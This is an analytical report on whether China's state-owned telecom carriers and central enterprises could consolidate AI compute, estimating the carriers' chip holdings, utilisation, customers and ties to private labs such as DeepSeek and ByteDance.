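# China's State Telecom Carriers and Central Enterprises as Hosts of Consolidated AI Compute

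## What are China's central enterprises, and what would consolidating AI compute in them mean?

China's central enterprises are about a hundred companies owned by the central government and supervised by the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). They include the big oil companies, the main power grid operator, the arms makers, and the three carriers that run nearly all of the country's phone and internet networks: China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. In recent years the carriers have also become large operators of AI data centres, which gives outsiders reason to ask whether Beijing could use them to gather the country's AI computing power in one place for a single purpose.

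### The shareholder and the Party

The State Council, China's cabinet, set up SASAC in 2003 to act as the state's shareholder. Under a 2008 law on the state-owned assets of enterprises, SASAC collects returns, takes part in major decisions and chooses managers, but must otherwise stay out of running the business. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, not SASAC, regulates and licenses the carriers.

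At a press conference on 28 January 2026, SASAC said the central enterprises had combined assets of more than 95 trillion yuan, and that in 2025 they made 2.5 trillion yuan in profit and 5.1 trillion in fixed-asset investment (Jiang 2026, *国资委:扎实做好新央企组建和战略性重组*, Securities Times). SASAC steers these companies largely by setting targets. For 2026 it wants their value added to keep growing, if possible as fast as GDP, and it grades them on total profit and five ratios, including return on equity and research spending. A carrier executive who took AI chips away from paying customers would score lower on profit unless SASAC changed its grading criteria.

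It can also reorganise the companies themselves, and mergers ordered by the owner are routine in this part of the economy. Jiang reports two new central enterprises in 2025, China Yajiang Group and China Changan Automobile Group, and a batch of eight deals in which 17 organisations agreed to combine specialised businesses in fields including new materials and AI. SASAC promised more such restructuring in 2026, along with a bigger push on its "AI+" campaign.

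The Communist Party, not shareholders, chooses the leaders of the most important central enterprises. Its personnel office, the Central Organization Department, selects the chairman and president at about fifty of them, including all three carriers, and those posts carry the rank of vice-minister. SASAC's Party committee handles most of the other appointments. The chairman is usually also secretary of the company's Party committee, which discusses major decisions before the board votes on them. The Party moves executives between companies much as it moves officials, even among the three carriers, which compete for customers. In 2004 it reshuffled the carriers' top managers, and in 2015 the chairmen of China Telecom and China Unicom swapped jobs.

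### Two layers, three carriers

Each carrier has an unlisted parent group, which is the central enterprise proper, and below it a listed company that publishes accounts and whose shares anyone can buy. China Mobile's listed company, China Mobile Limited, was founded in Hong Kong in 1997, and its shares trade there and in Shanghai. According to its *Interim Report 2026* (2026), the parent held about 68.67% of the shares at 30 June 2026, nearly all of them through a chain of holding companies in Hong Kong and the British Virgin Islands. Public investors held the other 31.33%, mostly as Hong Kong shares. The listed company owns the operating subsidiaries in all 31 mainland provinces and regions.

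The Chinese state clearly controls the company, and rating agencies give it the same credit rating as the state. But public investors own nearly a third of the listed company, so it has to account to them for its assets, including data centres, whereas the parent has no public shareholders.

China Mobile is the largest of the three carriers, with 1.011 billion mobile customers, 457,000 employees and revenue of 538 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. China Telecom and China Unicom share most of the remaining market. *China’s telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson*, a blog post from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, counts 1.828 billion mobile users across the three and a small fourth operator in late November 2025. Growth no longer comes from the phone business, and Ning, in *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*, describes all three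 moving investment from networks to computing.

The companies best known for Chinese AI models are private. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax began as start-ups, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are internet companies with large clouds. The state regulates them, and state funds hold small stakes in some, but the Organization Department does not pick their chief executives.

### What compute is and how to count it

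AI compute means the chips that do the arithmetic for AI models, together with the power, cooling and wiring they need. The arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A training run is measured by the total FLOP it uses, and a chip by the FLOP it performs per second. Chinese companies report the per-second figure, in PFLOPS (a quadrillion operations per second) or EFLOPS (a thousand PFLOPS), and call it "intelligent computing capacity" to distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers.

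Computing capacity also depends on numerical precision. Many AI chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a capacity figure that doesn't state the precision can be off by a factor of two. The usual benchmark is the Nvidia H100, which performs about 0.99 PFLOPS at 16 bits. On that basis, the 112,700 PFLOPS that China Mobile reported for mid-2026 is roughly 114,000 H100-equivalents. The reported total is a theoretical peak and, according to a footnote, includes rented capacity as well as the company's own.

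How the chips are used matters as much as how many there are. Training splits one huge calculation across thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results and waiting for the slowest among them. It works best on identical chips, in one place or connected by extremely fast links, running without interruption for weeks or months. Inference means answering users' requests with a finished model. Each request occupies only a few chips for a short time, so a company can spread the work over many modest sites near its customers. The distinction still holds, but it is somewhat less sharp than it was, because modern training includes long stretches in which the model generates practice answers, and that work is easier to spread across distant sites.

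Some arithmetic shows why size matters. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents runs at 40% of its peak speed, which is respectable:

10,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

A cluster of 10,000 H100s would train GPT-4 in about 58 days. A run fifty times larger, 10²⁷ FLOP, would take the same cluster eight years. Finishing that run in 150 days would take about 195,000 H100-equivalents working as one machine. Nobody outside the leading labs knows exactly how much compute their biggest runs now use, but 10²⁷ FLOP is a more sensible bar for 2026 than GPT-4. The "10,000-card cluster" often featured in Chinese announcements is substantial, but by this estimate it belongs to the frontier of three years ago. If its cards are slower than an H100, it falls further short.

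### Where the question comes from

The worry about a rival state gathering compute is a worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed that the US race to AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program", the first recommendation in its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The chapter also cites China's own past crash programs, including Project 596, which produced its atomic bomb in 1964. It treats state-owned companies mostly as channels for money, and lists Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as the main holders of China's cloud computing, with 72% of the domestic market between them.

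In April 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gave a far more detailed picture. It is a forecast in the form of a story, written by a team that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, some 3 million H100-equivalents. The General Secretary then starts nationalising AI research around the leading lab, a fictional company named DeepCent, and builds a giant data centre for it beside the Tianwan nuclear plant. The collective led by DeepCent uses almost half of the country's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the new site.

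The story's footnotes explain why the state gathers only half of existing compute and 80% of new chips. The rest of the existing compute is running recommendation algorithms and other services, and much of it sits in small clusters too far apart to help. Other buyers had already placed large orders for new chips and did not want to give everything to the national effort. Even in a story about all-out mobilisation, existing compute is hard to collect, and the state does better by redirecting chips that have not yet been delivered.

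Events have moved more slowly than *AI 2027* forecast. The AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI progress in 2025 moved at 58–66% of the scenario's pace, and mid-2026 passed without any nationalisation of the Chinese labs.

In the story, compute is consolidated in a private lab. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that agencies including the National Development and Reform Commission were drafting a 2 trillion yuan plan for a national network of AI data centres, with the state carriers China Mobile and China Telecom among the operators. Central enterprises can afford this, since it comes to 400 billion yuan a year if spread over five years, and they invested 5.1 trillion in 2025. *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* (Tomás) quotes Guang Yang of the research firm Omdia, who thought the plan might let state-owned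 telecom companies "take a central role" in an industry that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent dominate. Yang is talking about market structure, though, and his comments don't imply a secret AGI project. He adds that the carriers' AI data centres are less well used than those of competitors with Nvidia chips, because customers find it slow and difficult to move their software to Chinese chips.

The 2026 Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Beijing has so many ways to pressure private labs that it has little need to seize them, and is instead building a "strategic exoskeleton" around them. As one example, the essay cites SASAC's pressure on central enterprises to invest in compute. On this view, state companies supply the infrastructure while private labs keep doing the research.

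Analysts disagree about whether Beijing wants AGI. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* presents the question as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, holds that state institutions, elite labs and companies are already mobilising together. But six months later, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers is explicitly not AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

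The official texts support Chan's view. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments on the five-year plan for 2026–2030, Johanna Costigan points out that the plan only encourages exploring paths towards "general-purpose" AI, and that the government's 2026 work report does not mention the subject. But Paul Triolo notes in the same collection that the plan also includes looking into building ultra-large computing clusters. A published plan is weak evidence about a program its owners would want to hide, so the build-out deserves attention whatever terms the official texts use.

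*China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown University's CSET, proposed a "watchboard" of indicators for tracking China's progress towards general AI. It included lists of keywords and focused heavily on research approaches such as brain-inspired computing. A system like that would be better at detecting a new laboratory than a telecom carrier filling data centres with AI chips.

### Four tests for consolidation

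"Consolidation" can mean almost anything from a shared booking system to a wartime takeover. Here it means that four things are true at once.

1. One company owns the chips. A common shareholder is not enough: SASAC stands behind all three carriers, but they have separate boards, accounts and outside investors. Rented chips do not count, and neither does a hall that a carrier leases to a tenant who brings the hardware.
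2. The chips sit in sites large enough for frontier training. By the arithmetic above, that now means something like 200,000 H100-equivalents able to work on one model, and the bar rises every year.
3. One authority can take capacity from paying users and give it to someone else. Software that sends jobs to idle machines falls short of this. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, describes the planned national computing network as a way to route work to underused data centres, and nobody loses a machine that way.
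4. The chips actually go to frontier models, either to train them or to run the experiments behind them.

Each test can be met without the others. Merging the three carriers would meet the first without moving any chips. A private company with a huge cluster meets the first two, but the state may never direct how the cluster is used. The state can also gain authority over compute without a change of owner. The same USCC chapter that called for an American AGI program also recommended a "DX rating" for AI goods, the Pentagon's top priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others. The Cairo Review argues more generally that what matters is who holds the right to decide, and that Beijing can make a private lab work as a national asset "without changing the nameplate on the door".

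The fourth test, frontier use, can also be met first. A private lab that rents a carrier's cluster to train its next model is putting state-owned chips to frontier use under an ordinary commercial contract. A fleet could also pass the first three tests and fail the fourth, if the state owned every chip, gathered them on a few sites and had full power to reassign them, but used them for work such as hospital scans and traffic lights. Yang, for instance, advises filling the carriers' data centres by starting with government-funded work in healthcare, transport and smart cities.

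## How much AI compute do the three state carriers have?

The three carriers probably own between 150 and 190 EFLOPS of AI chips. Their advertised totals add up to 277 EFLOPS, but include rented machines and machines that belong to other companies. Even the larger figure is only about 13% of the 2,185 EFLOPS the government counted nationwide at the end of June 2026.

### What each carrier counts

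China Mobile's 112,700 PFLOPS, or 112.7 EFLOPS, combines chips the company installed itself with chips it rents. Judging from older figures, a large part is probably rented. MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025) reports that China Mobile had 29.2 EFLOPS of its own at the end of 2024 and planned to reach a little over 34 during 2025. If it kept to that plan, it would have had to more than triple its own capacity in the next six months to own the whole 112.7.

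*AI时代的铺路人，中国移动的算力使命*, a business column by 司库财经 (2026), gives one higher figure for the compute China Mobile owns, 73.8 EFLOPS in October 2026. The column doesn't define the number but lists it right after the 29.2, as if it were the next point in the same self-built series. It also uses a national total that is a year out of date. Because this evidence is weak, this report uses 74 EFLOPS only as the top of a plausible range.

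China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports 118.8 EFLOPS of "self-owned and accessed" capacity and, separately, 70.8 EFLOPS of its own. The Chinese-language filing, China Telecom's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), shows that the larger figure covers everything managed by Xirang, the company's scheduling platform, which sends customers' jobs to connected data centres regardless of who owns them. The remaining 48 EFLOPS therefore belong to others. Some of that may be customers' own equipment, since the company also sells Xirang as a tool for managing it.

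China Unicom's figure is the vaguest of the three. Its *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) reports more than 45 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, without stating the numerical precision or who owns the capacity. China Daily (2025) reported that the company's chairman had announced a target of 45 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, and China Unicom's *Annual Report 2025* gave that same figure. Six months later it had hardly changed, although the company had raised its spending on computing by over 80% from a year earlier. The new chips may not yet have been running, or the company may not have updated the number.

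All three fleets have grown fast since 2024, but only China Telecom's growth can be measured like for like, and only over a short period. China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* lists 46 EFLOPS owned and 91 in total. By June 2026 its owned compute had grown by 54%, while its accessed compute had grown only from 45 to 48 EFLOPS, so nearly all the growth came from the company's own chips. A profile of China Unicom by the Swiss business school IMD, apparently from early 2025, gives just over 17 EFLOPS, which would mean its fleet has grown more than two and a half times. China Mobile's total is almost four times its self-built figure for the end of 2024, but part of the increase comes from counting rented chips.

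| Carrier | Reported, mid-2026 | What the figure includes | Own chips | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 112.7 EFLOPS (FP16) | Self-built and rented | Perhaps 34–74 EFLOPS | 29.2 self-built, end of 2024 |
| China Telecom | 118.8 EFLOPS | Owned, plus others' machines on Xirang | 70.8 EFLOPS | 46 owned, end of 2025 |
| China Unicom | Over 45 EFLOPS | Not stated | About 45 EFLOPS at most | Over 17, around early 2025 |

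Simply adding the reported totals would risk counting the same chips twice. Suppose a private company rents a cluster to China Mobile and also connects it to Xirang: both carriers would include it. A safer upper limit takes China Mobile's whole total, China Telecom's owned chips and all of China Unicom's:

112.7 + 70.8 + 45 ≈ 229 EFLOPS

Replacing China Mobile's 112.7 with 34 to 74 gives the range of 150 to 190. These figures cover only the listed companies, so any chips that their unlisted parents hold directly would add to the total.

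### What the fleets are worth in H100s

China Mobile specifies 16-bit precision for its compute total but does not say whether it uses "dense" or "sparse" speeds. The dense speed counts every multiplication the chip performs. Some chips can skip half the multiplications when a model's numbers contain zeros in a fixed pattern, and chip makers often advertise this doubled, sparse speed, although training rarely benefits from it. The 114,000 H100-equivalents given earlier assumes dense speeds. If China Mobile used sparse speeds, its fleet is equivalent to about 57,000 H100s.

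One way to look for this sort of inflation is to divide a site's capacity by its number of chips. In September 2025 a China Unicom centre in the western city of Xining had 3,579 PFLOPS from nearly 23,000 Chinese-made chips, or 0.16 PFLOPS per chip, according to The Standard's *China spotlights major data center project using domestic chips*. The largest group, 16,384 cards from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, provides 1,945 PFLOPS, or 0.12 per card, according to the research firm TrendForce. The cards from other makers must then average about 0.25.

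The T-Head number appears to be a dense figure. TrendForce compares the card with the H20, a cut-down chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, which performs about 0.15 PFLOPS at dense 16-bit precision. If the 0.12 were a doubled figure, the card would be less than half as fast as an H20 and so unlikely to be used as a substitute. This evidence comes from one site belonging to one carrier, so it doesn't show how China Mobile counts, but it makes 114,000 the better guess.

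The same calculations show that the number of cards is a poor measure of computing power. The 23,000 chips in Xining are equivalent to about 3,600 H100s. A 10,000-card cluster built from the kinds of card used there would be equivalent to between 1,200 and 2,500.

The three carriers' combined 150 to 190 EFLOPS is equivalent to roughly 150,000 to 190,000 H100s. By the previous section's estimate, a frontier training run in 2026 uses about 195,000 H100-equivalents, working as one machine for five months. If all the carriers' chips were in a single building, they would be just about enough for one such run, with none left for customers. A later section covers whether chips at separate sites could work together that way.

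### The carriers' share of the national total

*China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a national monitoring system covered 1.37 million PFLOPS, about 72% of the country's intelligent computing capacity. That implies a national total of about 1.9 million PFLOPS, of which China Mobile's 112,700 would be about 6%.

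The dates don't quite match, though. China's total is growing so quickly that a few months make a visible difference:

- 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026)
- about 1,900 EFLOPS in spring 2026, implied by Wang and Wu's figures
- 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, from China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026)
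- 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, from 周 and 赵 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*

The carriers' figures are for the same date as the June total, so the shares here are of that total. China Mobile has 5%, China Telecom's own chips make up about 3%, and China Unicom's make up 2%. The three carriers' combined share is 7–9% using the range for what they own, and a little over 10% using the upper limit of 229 EFLOPS.

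The definitions match only loosely. Officials don't specify the numerical precision for the national figure, so it may mix 16-bit and other ratings. China Mobile's 5% is also a share of what it operates, including machines owned by other companies. If the June total is all dense 16-bit capacity, it equals 2.2 million H100-equivalents, compared with the about 3 million that *AI 2027* imagined for China around that time. A factor-of-two error in the national total would greatly affect such comparisons, but the carriers still would not be the main holders of Chinese AI compute. Most of it is with internet companies and in centres backed by local governments. China Telecom's share is rising slowly, as its own fleet grew by 54% in the first half of 2026 while the national total grew by 37%.

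One American site already had more compute in July 2025 than the three carriers probably own today. Elon Musk said that month that his company xAI was training on 230,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus site in Memphis, and most of those were H100s or better. Developers in the United States have since moved on to sites of about a gigawatt. With Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, a gigawatt can power something like a million H100-equivalents, or roughly five times the carriers' combined holdings.

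### Where the machines are

China Mobile describes its network as "4+N+31+X", meaning four areas of high demand, a number of central nodes, one node for each of the 31 mainland provinces and regions, and an open-ended set of edge nodes. The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company had several clusters of more than 10,000 chips, 12 regional AI computing centres and 1,500 edge nodes. Edge nodes are small installations near users that can answer requests quickly but are of no use for training a large model.

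Caixin's *中国移动：2027年算力投资1000亿元 投入7个吉瓦级数据中心* (2026) quotes Chen Zhongyue of China Mobile on plans for several very large clusters, bigger than the 10,000-card ones already built. Chen was chairman of China Unicom when he announced that company's 45 EFLOPS target in July 2025. The Party regularly moves managers between the carriers, including those who oversee AI compute plans.

China Telecom has built four clusters of 10,000 chips each. If their chips resemble those in Xining, the four clusters hold between 5 and 10 EFLOPS, or 7–14% of the compute the company owns. Huawei's newest chips are considerably faster, so the share may be higher, but much of the company's compute must be outside these clusters. Some of it is in smaller provincial pools for inference, such as those in Beijing and Jiangsu.

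China Unicom's fleet was even more scattered, at least at first. IMD's 17 EFLOPS were spread over more than 300 clusters, an average of 57 PFLOPS each, equivalent to 57 H100s. Some must have been far bigger and many others tiny. The company has since built its own 10,000-chip centres.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, says in its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end cards with at least one EFLOPS of capacity. For inference, or for training models with tens of billions of parameters or fewer, about 100 PFLOPS is enough. By this standard, each carrier has at least a few sites that could train a large foundation model and many smaller ones suited to inference. But CAICT's threshold for foundation models is far below the frontier, since one EFLOPS is the capacity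 of about a thousand H100s.

Chinese compute is quite concentrated by region. Wang and Wu report that by the end of March 2026, more than 80% of the country's intelligent computing capacity was in the eight hubs of East Data, West Computing, a national program that steers data centres towards regions with cheap land and energy. But each hub is a whole region where many companies run many separate buildings, rather than one large computer.

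The carriers' data centers are much larger than their own AI chips require. China Telecom has nearly 8 gigawatts of power capacity and 16 campuses in the 100-megawatt class. The 3.2 gigawatts it reported at the end of 2025 measured power available at the racks, so the two figures don't show growth. If its 70.8 EFLOPS came entirely from chips like the average one in Xining, it would have about 450,000 chips. At a generous 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 0.9 gigawatts. The other 7 gigawatts must be for ordinary servers, tenants' equipment and rooms not yet filled with either.

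This makes power capacity a poor guide to how much AI compute a carrier controls. China Unicom's count of 1.15 million "standard cabinets" is similarly uninformative. A standard cabinet is an accounting unit of 2.5 kilowatts, and a server with eight H100s needs about four cabinets' worth of power. The cabinets total 2.9 gigawatts, but the figure doesn't show how much of that powers AI chips.

### Whose chips fill them

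The three state carriers increasingly use Chinese chips, which they buy from at least half a dozen makers. They bought some foreign chips when customers wanted them, but MLex found that Nvidia's H20 sold mainly to private companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. China Mobile has promised that the computing network it plans to finish by 2028 will run entirely on domestic chips.

China Mobile's 2025–26 tender for AI equipment included a package reserved for the "CANN ecosystem". CANN is the software layer that programs need to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, much as most AI software elsewhere depends on Nvidia's CUDA. China Mobile had in effect chosen Huawei before any bids came in, and the bidding decided which companies would assemble the servers. The three winners, Henan Kunlun Technology, Sichuan Huakun Zhenyu and Wuhan Yangtze Computing Technology, all build servers around Ascend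 processors.

Other companies supply chips to individual sites. China Mobile uses Biren's chips at its centre in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, and Cambricon helped build its centre in Harbin. China Telecom's main showcase is in Shaoguan, Guangdong province, where it and Huawei have opened an Ascend "supernode", a group of chips wired so tightly that software can treat them almost as one. In April 2026 China Telecom added a cluster of 10,000 Zhenwu chips from Alibaba's T-Head there, which Quartz (2026) reported could grow to 100,000. According to Capital Brief's *Alibaba and China Telecom launch 10,000-chip AI data centre using own chips*, China Telecom owns and operates the site, so Alibaba is a supplier. China Telecom has also invested in two younger chip companies, Moore Threads and MetaX.

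MLex reports that China Telecom owns the centre in Xining, while The Standard and TrendForce name China Unicom as the owner. All three are clearly describing the same centre, since they name T-Head as the main supplier and trace the news to the same September 2025 broadcast by the state network CCTV. T-Head's 16,384 cards out of nearly 23,000 also match the 72% share that The Standard reports. MLex appears to be mistaken, and the centre belongs to China Unicom. It was unfinished at the time, with 20,000 PFLOPS planned, over five times what was installed.

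Having chips from several suppliers makes the carriers' compute harder to use. Software written for Ascend does not run on a T-Head or Cambricon card without extra work, and a training run that spans several kinds of chip has to wait for the slowest. China Telecom reports that Xirang can handle more than 20 types of chip, which is impressive engineering but also shows how fragmented the fleet has become. A carrier with one kind of chip could be in a much better position than a carrier with ten kinds and the same number of EFLOPS.

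### How busy the chips are

The carriers report heavy use of their computing facilities. China Mobile says more than 90% of its "in-service" resources are in use, and China Telecom reports 94% utilization for its intelligent computing. China Unicom reports a different measure, the share of its cabinets that are occupied, which is 74%.

None of these figures measures how much of the time the chips are actually calculating, which is what an engineer would want to know. A customer who reserves a thousand chips for a year and runs them only at weekends may well count as full use. "In-service" presumably excludes chips that the company has installed but not yet put on sale, a significant omission for a fleet growing this fast.

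The figures also fit poorly with years of complaints about idle data centres. In early 2025 the press in China and abroad described new AI centres standing largely empty, many of them built by local governments and investors who had no customers lined up. CAICT's 2025 report confirms the pattern in milder language, noting large differences in how heavily AI centres were used and singling out those led by local governments or state investment platforms. Its follow-up, *智能算力服务研究报告* (April 2026), still describes incompatible hardware, network bottlenecks and a mismatch of supply and demand as growing constraints on the industry. Guang Yang of Omdia thought the carriers' AI centres were less well used than those of rivals with Nvidia chips.

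Low utilisation was still a problem in September 2026. China Daily reported that, at a conference that month, the industry ministry's chief engineer named better utilisation as one of the next steps. CAICT's chief engineer said the focus of policy had shifted from building facilities to whether people could find and use them.

Revenue provides a rough independent check. China Mobile earned 5.3 billion yuan from intelligent computing services in the first half of 2026, up 130% on a year earlier. Divided by 114,000 H100-equivalents and the 4,344 hours in those six months, that is about 10.7 yuan, or $1.60, per H100-equivalent per hour. Western cloud companies charged very roughly $2 an hour for an H100 in 2025. The hourly figure may be too high because the revenue probably includes some software and support, or too low because the fleet was smaller at the start of the year. Either way, it suggests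 that most of the fleet is rented out.

So the carriers' claims and the complaints can both be largely true. The worst idle capacity is in centres that local governments promoted. The carriers, which have sales teams in every province and sell to government departments, have found customers for most of theirs. How those customers use the chips is less certain. China Unicom has the most obvious slack, about 300,000 unoccupied cabinets with 0.75 gigawatts of power. That space is for future chips, though, and it shrank in the first half of 2026, when the company added about 50,000 cabinets and filled nearly 60,000.

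High utilisation limits how much compute anyone could gather quickly. If China Telecom's 94% figure is right, its unused chips amount to about 4 EFLOPS, or 4,300 H100-equivalents, spread across many sites. Any more would have to come from customers who are already paying for it.

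## Who uses the carriers' compute, and how do they stand to the private labs?

Paying customers, including government bodies, hospitals and other state companies, appear to use most of the carriers' AI chips. The big private labs deal with the carriers mainly as tenants who bring their own chips and as the source of many of the models the carriers sell.

### Four businesses, four kinds of control

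| Business | Who owns the chips | Who decides what runs |
|---|---|---|
| Letting space and power | The tenant | The tenant |
| Renting out chips | The carrier, or a company it rents from | The customer, until the contract ends |
| Selling model access by the token | Usually the carrier | The carrier chooses the models, customers send the requests |
| Developing its own models | The carrier, or a company it rents from | The carrier |

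A landlord's contract covers a hall, electricity, cooling and a network line. The tenant installs its own servers and usually pays for the power it reserves, often for years at a time. The carrier may not own the building. Range Intelligent, a data-centre company near Beijing, disclosed around the time of its 2022 stock-market listing that it sold most of its capacity to China Telecom, which added network connections and passed it on to end users, the largest of which was ByteDance. China Telecom was a middleman between two private companies and owned neither the hall nor the servers.

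Someone who rents chips reserves a number of them by the hour, month or year and chooses which jobs to run. The carrier can take the machines back because it runs the software that allocates them. China Mobile's half-year report describes a new Office of Computing Power, which is to plan and schedule the company's computing resources centrally. China Mobile also rents compute itself. If it owns 34 to 74 of its 112.7 EFLOPS, it rents the other 39 to 79 and will have to return that capacity when the leases end.

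Token sales are newer. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and model services charge by the number of tokens they read and write. The carrier loads a model onto its machines, and because buyers don't reserve chips, it can shift capacity from one model to another. Customers may notice nothing worse than slower replies. *MWC Shanghai 2026 Reveals China's AI Infrastructure Lead* (2026), an opinion piece on a state news site, puts the price of the three carriers' token plans at 9.9 yuan a month.

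The carriers also use AI themselves. China Mobile's assistant, Lingxi, has over 130 million monthly users, and China Telecom says AI in its own operations has produced 1.4 billion yuan in cumulative savings and efficiency gains. Both companies also train models, but training is probably not the main use of their chips.

### What the accounts suggest

China Mobile publishes the most useful numbers. In the first half of 2026 it earned 52.9 billion yuan from computing services, including 19.0 billion from data centres and 5.3 billion from intelligent computing. Data-centre revenue grew by 13.2%, and the part from AI data centres (AIDC) grew by 486%.

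That 486% sounds enormous, but the company doesn't give the amount in yuan. It is possible to work out a rough ceiling. Data-centre revenue rose by about 2.2 billion yuan in all. If AIDC revenue grew by 486%, about 83% of it is new. So unless ordinary data-centre revenue shrank, AIDC revenue can't have been more than

2.2 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 2.7 billion yuan

or about 14% of the data-centre business. Most of what China Mobile earns as a landlord must still come from halls full of ordinary servers, and it earned about twice as much from intelligent computing services as it can have earned from AI halls.

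None of this directly shows how much compute China Mobile keeps for itself, because own use brings in no revenue. But the 5.3 billion yuan averages about $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour across the whole fleet. If China Mobile had kept half of its chips for its own models, customers would have paid about $3.20 per H100-equivalent per hour for the rest. That is well above what Western clouds charged for a real H100 in 2025, and customers find Chinese chips harder to use, so own use is probably well under half. This estimate of own use would be too low if much of the revenue came from software and support.

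The same check isn't possible for the other two. China Telecom reports that intelligent computing revenue rose by 95.0% and AIDC revenue by 9.3%, but it doesn't give the amounts. The two companies' AIDC growth rates are so far apart that they can hardly refer to the same kind of business. China Telecom seems to apply the label to a mature data-centre business, and China Mobile to a small new one.

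China Unicom (2026) reports 41.9 billion yuan of "computing power revenue" for the first half of 2026, up 13%. This total is a poor measure of AI compute because it combines computing services, data centres, "digital smart applications" and cloud-AI services. *China Unicom AI revenue soars 147% year-on-year* (Lin, 2026) puts data-centre revenue at 28.1 billion yuan for 2025. If half of that came in the first six months, the 11% growth since then implies about 15.6 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, or 37% of the total. The 147% in the title is the growth in AI-related revenue in 2025, which includes rented compute, model applications and data services.

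The label "AI" in these accounts generally needs careful reading. China Mobile's "AI services" grew by 0.9% to 49.3 billion yuan, almost as much as computing earned, but that category includes e-commerce and the company's video and culture business.

### Customers the state already owns

GSMA's *Operator Best Practices* (2025), a set of promotional case studies from the mobile industry's trade association, shows what a typical large customer buys. In one case, China Mobile worked for China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), another central enterprise, on Kunlun, an AI model for the oil and chemical industry. China Mobile built an 80-billion-parameter model that handles text, images and other data, and a three-tier computing network for running AI in data centres and on site. The uses include answering customers' calls, drafting engineering documents and warning refinery operators when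 a distillation unit starts to drift from normal operation.

CNPC pays standard prices for ready-made models, software and compute, and pays for custom development and maintenance by the amount of work. China Mobile's platform runs more than 80 training and inference tasks for the project and manages models from several suppliers. China Mobile also has staff working inside CNPC's operations, and moving the compute elsewhere would interrupt both companies' work.

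The other customers in the collection are similar. China Mobile also works with Sinochem and the state grain reserve company on farming and grain storage. China Unicom checks medical images for 230 institutions, and China Telecom has a teaching platform in more than 2,000 schools. Nearly all of this work needs no more than inference and modest specialised training.

### The private labs as tenants

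The carriers rarely name the AI companies that rent from them, and China Mobile gives only a total for its government and business customers, 33.8 million. The best public evidence is about the companies that rent data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, maps more than 1,000 data centres. It counts just over 24 gigawatts of capacity in China and estimates that the state carriers own a third, down from a majority in the 2010s. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the capacity and rents nearly all of what it occupies.

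A third of 24 gigawatts is 8, which agrees fairly well with the rack power the carriers report. China Telecom reports 3.2 gigawatts and China Unicom 2.9, leaving about 2 for China Mobile. So the carriers own a far larger share of China's data-centre space than of its AI chips, of which they own 7–9%.

It is unclear how much of ByteDance's data centre space belongs to the carriers. Its largest known landlords are specialised companies. Cao and Cai (2026) reported in *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance* that ByteDance had ordered about 500 megawatts from VNET, a record for that company. But Everlyn and her co-authors estimate that VNET and GDS, the two Chinese landlords listed in the United States, took barely a third of the orders ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026. The rest went to dozens of other landlords or, as in Range's case,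 through a carrier that resold another company's hall. Private landlords can also have state investors. In 2023 Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, an arm of a provincial state-owned group, bought a large minority stake in VNET.

### Private models on state chips

The carriers sell access to many models made by other companies. China Telecom's TokenHub offers 142 models and China Unicom's UniAI platform more than 200, though both counts probably list different sizes and versions of the same model separately. China Mobile's platform, MoMA, selects among many models and has its own pool of chips.

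The carriers can take up a private lab's work quickly, as they did with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and demand soon exceeded its server capacity. On 6 February it stopped accepting top-ups for its paid API. By then the industry ministry had announced that all three carriers were offering DeepSeek's models. China Mobile put them in 13 computing centres, China Unicom prepared them for more than 270 cloud sites, and China Telecom added them to its Tianyi cloud and its Xirang platform.

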